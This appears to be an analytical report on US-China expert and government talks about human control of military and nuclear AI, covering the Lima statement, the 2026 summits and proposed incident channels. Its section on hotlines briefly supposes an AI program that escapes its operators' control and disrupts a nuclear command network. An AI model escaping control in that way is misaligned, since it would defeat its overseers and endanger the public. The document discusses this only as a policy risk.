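Xiao focuses less on the model than on US-China relations, which she describes as a security dilemma, where each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. Her examples are mostly American, including export controls and the Trump administration's stated aim of "winning the AI race". She recommends rebuilding basic trust first, whereas Kahl looks for measures that could work without much trust.

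In 2026 Brookings published *AI risks from non-state actors*, another paper by members of both delegations, which moved the series further from purely military subjects. Terrorists and criminals are easier for the two sides to discuss because neither has to talk about its own weapons.

### What the Chinese experts wrote in June 2026

Tsinghua's June 2026 report is a collection of five essays, all by Chinese researchers. It came out after Trump and Xi agreed in May to restart official talks on AI.

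In one essay, Sun argues that a complete ban on AI in NC3 is unrealistic and that the two countries should also consider AI's possible benefits. He proposes that they break nuclear systems and conflict scenarios into steps, identify the risks at each step, and then look for red lines both can accept. He would also extend the principle of human control to other powerful strategic weapons and have Track II experts start working out which ones. He advises the governments to be patient and to build on the existing principle before attempting substantive military talks.

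Qi Haotian of Peking University gives one reason a ban would be so hard to write. He argues that keeping AI away from "the button" is not enough, because militaries are embedding it at many points in large systems of people and machines. Together, Sun and Qi come close to saying that the 2024 affirmation covers the easiest part of the problem.

Qi also proposes a crisis channel that officials would use only to establish whether a dangerous anomaly is real, whether it is spreading, and whether someone has faked it, not to settle the crisis or assign blame. A short template would list what to exchange quickly: the time window, the sector affected, how confident each side is about who did it, any signs of forgery, and the steps taken to contain it. Officials might be able to share this within minutes, though it is much less than governments usually want to know.

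### The September 2026 proposals

In September 2026, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington, Sisson and Jiang published their proposals in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. According to AsiaOne, Sisson wants only humans to have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants red lines that would forbid AI, acting on its own, to decide to use nuclear weapons or to attack nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare systems.

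Both rules would, in effect, bar a machine from starting an attack on nuclear command but still allow a person to start one. Kahl's pledge is stricter because it would rule out using AI for such an attack even on a president's orders. Militaries may find this weaker restriction easier to accept, because they could keep their plans for cyberattacks and would only have to add a human decision. But the country attacked still could not tell whether a person or a program had started the attack, and if both countries trusted the restriction, a malfunction would look more deliberate than it does today.

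Jiang's other two proposals partly address this. He asks for a shared definition of "meaningful human control", which the glossaries left open, so that the two governments cannot use the same phrase to justify different amounts of machine autonomy. He also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents, on which one government could tell the other that an operation was accidental, unauthorized or still under investigation.

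A caller could lie, and a government that has lost control of its software may not know what happened. Qi's template handles the second problem better, because officials can report what they know without first finding the cause. Existing US-China hotlines have a poor record, but officials have shown interest in the idea. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that, by the American account of the late September summit, the two governments agreed to set up a communication channel for incidents involving "super intelligence".

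### Other channels

The Carnegie Endowment and the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies brought together American and Chinese experts to study cyber threats to nuclear command, and in 2021 they published *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability*. The study is more about hacking than AI, and its main concern is that even spying on a nuclear command system could lead to unwanted escalation. Americans and Chinese wrote it together as a single text, which the Brookings and Tsinghua teams have rarely done. Lu Chuanying, who co-wrote the study, also took part in the Brookings-Tsinghua talks. The field has so few specialists that similar conclusions from the two channels may partly reflect shared participants.

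In March 2024, American and Chinese scholars and former officials met in Shanghai for two days of nuclear talks, the first of their kind in five years. According to a Reuters report that June, the Americans raised the fear that China might use or threaten to use nuclear weapons if it were losing a war over Taiwan. The Chinese participants replied that China would not, because they were convinced it could win with conventional forces. This answer was more specific than anything in the Brookings-Tsinghua publications, but it did not commit the Chinese government, and the public knows of it mainly because participants spoke to reporters.

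Some channels cover US-China relations more broadly. The National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York think tank, held its annual Track II meeting on the subject in May 2026. Thornton and Sparkman (2026), in *The U.S.-China Relationship Heads Toward Stabilization*, report that participants disagreed about the causes of the tensions but saw stabilization as the most realistic near-term goal. American researchers also went to Shanghai and Beijing in 2026 to test ideas about shared AI risks. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing*, they argue that if Americans stay away, others will write the rules without them.

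### How far to trust the record

Almost everything public about the Brookings-Tsinghua talks comes from participants or funders, who have an interest in describing the talks as useful. There are no published minutes, so readers can check what the experts proposed but not who objected or which ideas the teams dropped.

The Chinese experts have ties to the state. The Tsinghua center says it does research commissioned by the foreign, science and finance ministries. According to Xiao and Zhu, both think tanks invited official observers and sent summaries to their governments, so the Americans also had contact with theirs. AI Safety in China, a newsletter, notes that the views of Chinese experts are not official policy but help shape the debate inside China.

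These ties make the experts less independent, but may also make them better informed about what Beijing would accept. Their statements are most informative where they go beyond the government's usual positions. Xiao's complaints about export controls could have come from a Foreign Ministry briefing, but Sun's remark that human oversight is often only symbolic goes beyond those positions and applies to Chinese systems as much as to American ones.

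Schneider said in 2025 that the United States had already published policies on military AI, while participants in the dialogue were still waiting for comparable ones from China. American experts could therefore point to a Pentagon directive, but they often had to take their Chinese counterparts at their word.

Skeptics of Track II ask why people outside government should be able to advance talks that governments find so difficult. Ryan Hass, who directs the China center at Brookings, says he has heard this question both in government and since leaving it. Some evidence supports the skeptics. Xiao acknowledged in 2025 that tensions between the two countries had limited the talks' progress and that each new round of sanctions made the talks harder. Qi claims that Track II talks have had "tangible policy impact" but gives no example.

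R. David Edelman of MIT, a former US official who has taken part in the series for seven years, answered the skeptics in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026), with Hass. He said that experts can explore where policies might overlap because governments can deny any connection with the result, and that officials lack the time for 100 hours of discussion or a 50-page study of every issue. He argues that Track II may supply better ideas than official talks, but does not claim that it has better access. Hass added that progress is "jagged", with several meetings that seem to achieve nothing followed by one that achieves a lot.

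Edelman's point about time is convincing. Busy officials seem unlikely to spend years on a glossary, and the proposals of 2025 and 2026 are far more specific than the essays of 2020. But the deniability he describes also means that outsiders will struggle to show that a government took an idea from the talks. Hass's point is similarly hard to test, because a dialogue that was about to produce something and one that never will could look the same for years.

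## What the two governments have agreed on human control

The United States already had a policy of keeping a human in charge of nuclear decisions before the Brookings and Tsinghua teams agreed on it. In its 2022 nuclear review, the Pentagon promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing or executing a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. In October 2024 the White House made this a rule for federal agencies, as Liang (2024) reports in *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*. Agencies cannot request a waiver from this rule, though they can from some of the other AI rules issued that day.

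The word "informing" extends the American rule to the people who tell a president that an attack is under way. The rule does not limit how much software those people use, so an officer who only reads out a computer's assessment still counts as a human in the loop.

Washington also wanted other nuclear powers to make the promise. Britain and France already had, and on 2 May 2024 a State Department official, Paul Dean, publicly urged China and Russia to follow. Twelve days later American and Chinese officials met in Geneva for the only official AI talks of the Biden years. The Americans complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese about American technology restrictions. Ryan Hass called the meeting "shambolic" in a 2026 Brookings podcast. He said nobody had done the diplomatic groundwork, so the delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they might achieve.

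### The Lima statement

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House, they agreed that their countries must "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary made the same point. On other military uses of AI, the two leaders said only that their countries should consider the risks carefully and develop the technology prudently and responsibly.

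China had never said this before, according to the NPR report *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (NHPR, 2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters it was an important first step for the two nuclear powers in dealing with a long-term strategic risk.

China agreed to the Lima sentence even though it was refusing to discuss nuclear weapons in most other ways. The two governments had held nuclear arms control talks in November 2023, but China then declined to continue them, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The Lima sentence, however, does not address the size or location of China's arsenal, the subjects China least wants to discuss.

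The sentence covers only the "decide" link of the nuclear command chain. It also leaves both countries free to attack each other's command networks, with or without AI.

Even for the decision to use nuclear weapons, the two governments have not agreed on what "human control" means. Suppose a leader orders, in peacetime, that missiles should launch automatically if sensors detect nuclear explosions and the capital goes silent. A human would have made the decision, but months before the launch. The Lima sentence does not clearly rule this out, but the American rule does, because it also requires a human to take part in carrying out the order.

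There is also no way to check whether either government keeps humans in control. Even if both militaries allowed inspections, engineers could change the software the next day, and inspectors could not tell from the code whether a president weighs the computer's advice or just accepts it.

### Whether the unofficial talks helped

The Brookings and Tsinghua teams listed the nuclear principle among their shared views in April 2024, seven months before the two presidents endorsed it in Lima. Colin Kahl told a Brookings audience in January 2025 that the American team was proud to see the endorsement. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation helped pay for the talks, attributed the progress to the publication of a common glossary. This cannot be right as stated, because each team wrote its own glossary, and the American one came out in August 2024, four months after the teams had announced the principle.

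At the same event, Xiao Qian made the more modest claim that the talks had met their original goals because they built understanding and trust among the experts. This claim was not about what persuaded the presidents.

The dates fit Kahl's account, but they fit others equally well. Kahl was in charge of policy at the Pentagon when it published the 2022 review, so on the American side the unofficial talks may have taken the idea from the government. It is unclear why China agreed. *China-US launch AI dialogue* (AI Safety in China, 2026) credits the Geneva meeting. This is compatible with Hass's low opinion of the meeting, since a badly prepared meeting can still give diplomats a subject to work on afterwards. China may also have agreed simply because it gave up nothing by accepting the sentence, and Xi gained something to show for a last meeting with Biden.

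The unofficial talks could have helped in a smaller way. Both think tanks sent summaries to their governments, so Chinese officials could have learned in spring 2024 that their own experts saw no harm in the principle and that influential Americans would welcome it. That would have made the principle safer to propose or accept. This is plausible, but no Chinese official has publicly confirmed it.

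### Three meetings in 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and China's foreign ministry then announced, without giving details, that the two governments would start an official dialogue on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from non-state actors and could begin within four to eight weeks. They did not begin in that time, and on 3 September Xiao Qian was still writing about the dialogue as a future event. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks on AI. She also faulted Beijing for not publishing an agenda, which left the Americans to shape most of it.

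Shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in late September, Bessent met Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. According to Lonergan, the Americans proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described these exchanges as part of consultations on economics and trade.

After the summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said both sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. But the Chinese government called them an "AI Dialogue" and a channel for "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China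 Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The difference is harmless here, but it is a reason to read both governments' accounts before treating anything as agreed.

That caution applies to the third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes him describing this in three ways. He said first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" the technology makes, then that it should not act autonomously in "major military actions", and later that no "major military operation" should start without a human. The first version could restrict a warship's automatic defenses against missiles, while the last would restrict very little, because governments do not start major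 operations without someone ordering them.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control. It presents this as his view, not as a joint commitment, and does not mention military decisions. Xi had used nearly the same words in a speech in Shanghai in July and again in Washington in September. Lonergan notes that China also thinks of AI security as protecting the regime and the Communist Party, so the phrase may be partly about control at home.

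| Statement | What it covers | What people must do |
|---|---|---|
| American rule, October 2024 | Informing and executing a president's nuclear decisions | Stay "in the loop" |
| Lima, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Control it |
| Xi in Shenzhen, by the Chinese account | AI in general | Control it |
| Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, by Bessent's account | Military decisions, or only major operations | Be involved |

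Bessent's version covers far more weapons than the Lima sentence but sets a weaker requirement, since a person can be involved in a decision without controlling it. China's silence does not prove him wrong, because official summaries leave things out. So far, however, the only source for the broader pledge is his television interview.

Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen that day. The three presidents promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but gave no steps. Sun Chenghao had suggested in May that China and the United States extend the Lima principle to other nuclear powers, including Russia. None of the points the Arms Control Association lists from the joint statement concerns AI. But Xi left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before China will discuss arms control, which could matter more in the long run.

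It is unclear whether the AI exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, but neither the Chinese account nor Reuters' report of his interview mentions such an exchange. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. The unfinished business Reuters describes for that meeting is about tariffs.

### Votes and signatures

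The two governments have been less willing to accept rules that other countries helped write. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command, control and communications. Neither the United States nor China supported it.

Both governments' support for the documents issued at international summits on responsible military AI has also declined. Both endorsed the call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. In Seoul in September 2024, the United States endorsed the final document and China did not, although two months later in Lima Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government signed at the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026.

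These refusals suggest that both governments would rather make general promises to each other than accept texts that might invite outside scrutiny of their command systems. They do not show that either country wants machines to control nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers often resist rules on their arsenals from countries without nuclear weapons, and the American rule of 2024 already went further than the Lima sentence.

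### Is the pledge empty?

A skeptic can say that neither country gave anything up in Lima, that nobody can check whether they are keeping their word, and that both have since avoided stronger commitments. Competition also continues to hinder cooperation. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News, in *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), that both sides want to avoid a catastrophe but their belief in AI's competitive value makes it very difficult to take aggressive action together. Xiao had advised against new technology restrictions just before a dialogue, but on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced chips.

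Lonergan accepts that the dialogue and incident channel have no means of enforcement or verification and would not restrain either country's AI. She thinks they should be judged as confidence-building measures rather than as arms control. Such measures are meant to reduce the risk of accidental escalation by making rivals more transparent to each other. She looks to those that Washington and Moscow adopted during the Cold War as a guide to what might work.

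A 1972 agreement gave American and Soviet warships rules and signals for operating near each other, and the two navies met every year to discuss violations. A 1988 agreement required each country to notify the other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile. Neither agreement needed inspectors, because each side could see for itself whether the other was complying.

Lonergan's standard is the fairer one for the incident channel, but the Lima sentence still falls short of it, because neither side can observe whether the other keeps a promise about what happens inside a command bunker. The sentence's value is mostly political. Officials in both countries can use it to argue against automating too much, and diplomats can build on its agreed wording, which is how Sun uses it. The incident channel could do more, because a government can see whether a warning arrives and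 whether it turns out to be true.

### The incident channel and the older hotlines

The United States and China already have hotlines, but they have often failed when the two countries needed them. After a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach senior Chinese officials. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed the country, China's defense minister declined a call from Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin. The Chinese defense ministry later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

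The equipment worked in 2023, but China chose not to take the call, apparently because doing so would have looked like accepting what the United States had done. A new line would not remove that reason, and a crisis over Taiwan would strengthen it.

An alert channel might still work better than a leaders' hotline, because the receiving side does not have to negotiate or even reply. A short message saying that a program has escaped its operators' control could be useful if someone reads it and passes it on. Convincing the receiver that the message is true would be harder, since the sender could be lying. The receiver would want evidence, such as technical details that let its own engineers recognize and stop the program.

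The channel may also be run by the wrong officials for a nuclear crisis. Bessent and trade officials led the negotiations, and Bessent describes the channel as a way to report serious AI incidents. At the September summit, the governments separately agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). An AI program that disrupted a nuclear command network would fall under both channels. Unless officials decide in advance which one to use, they could lose several of the few minutes they have to respond.

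Xiao proposes starting with named emergency contacts in the relevant agencies. She points out that companies and universities have much of the knowledge about advanced AI, while governments have the authority to act in a crisis. A contact would therefore need to reach both an engineer who understands the failure and an official who can tell the military to wait. As of 17 November, the two governments had not publicly said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).
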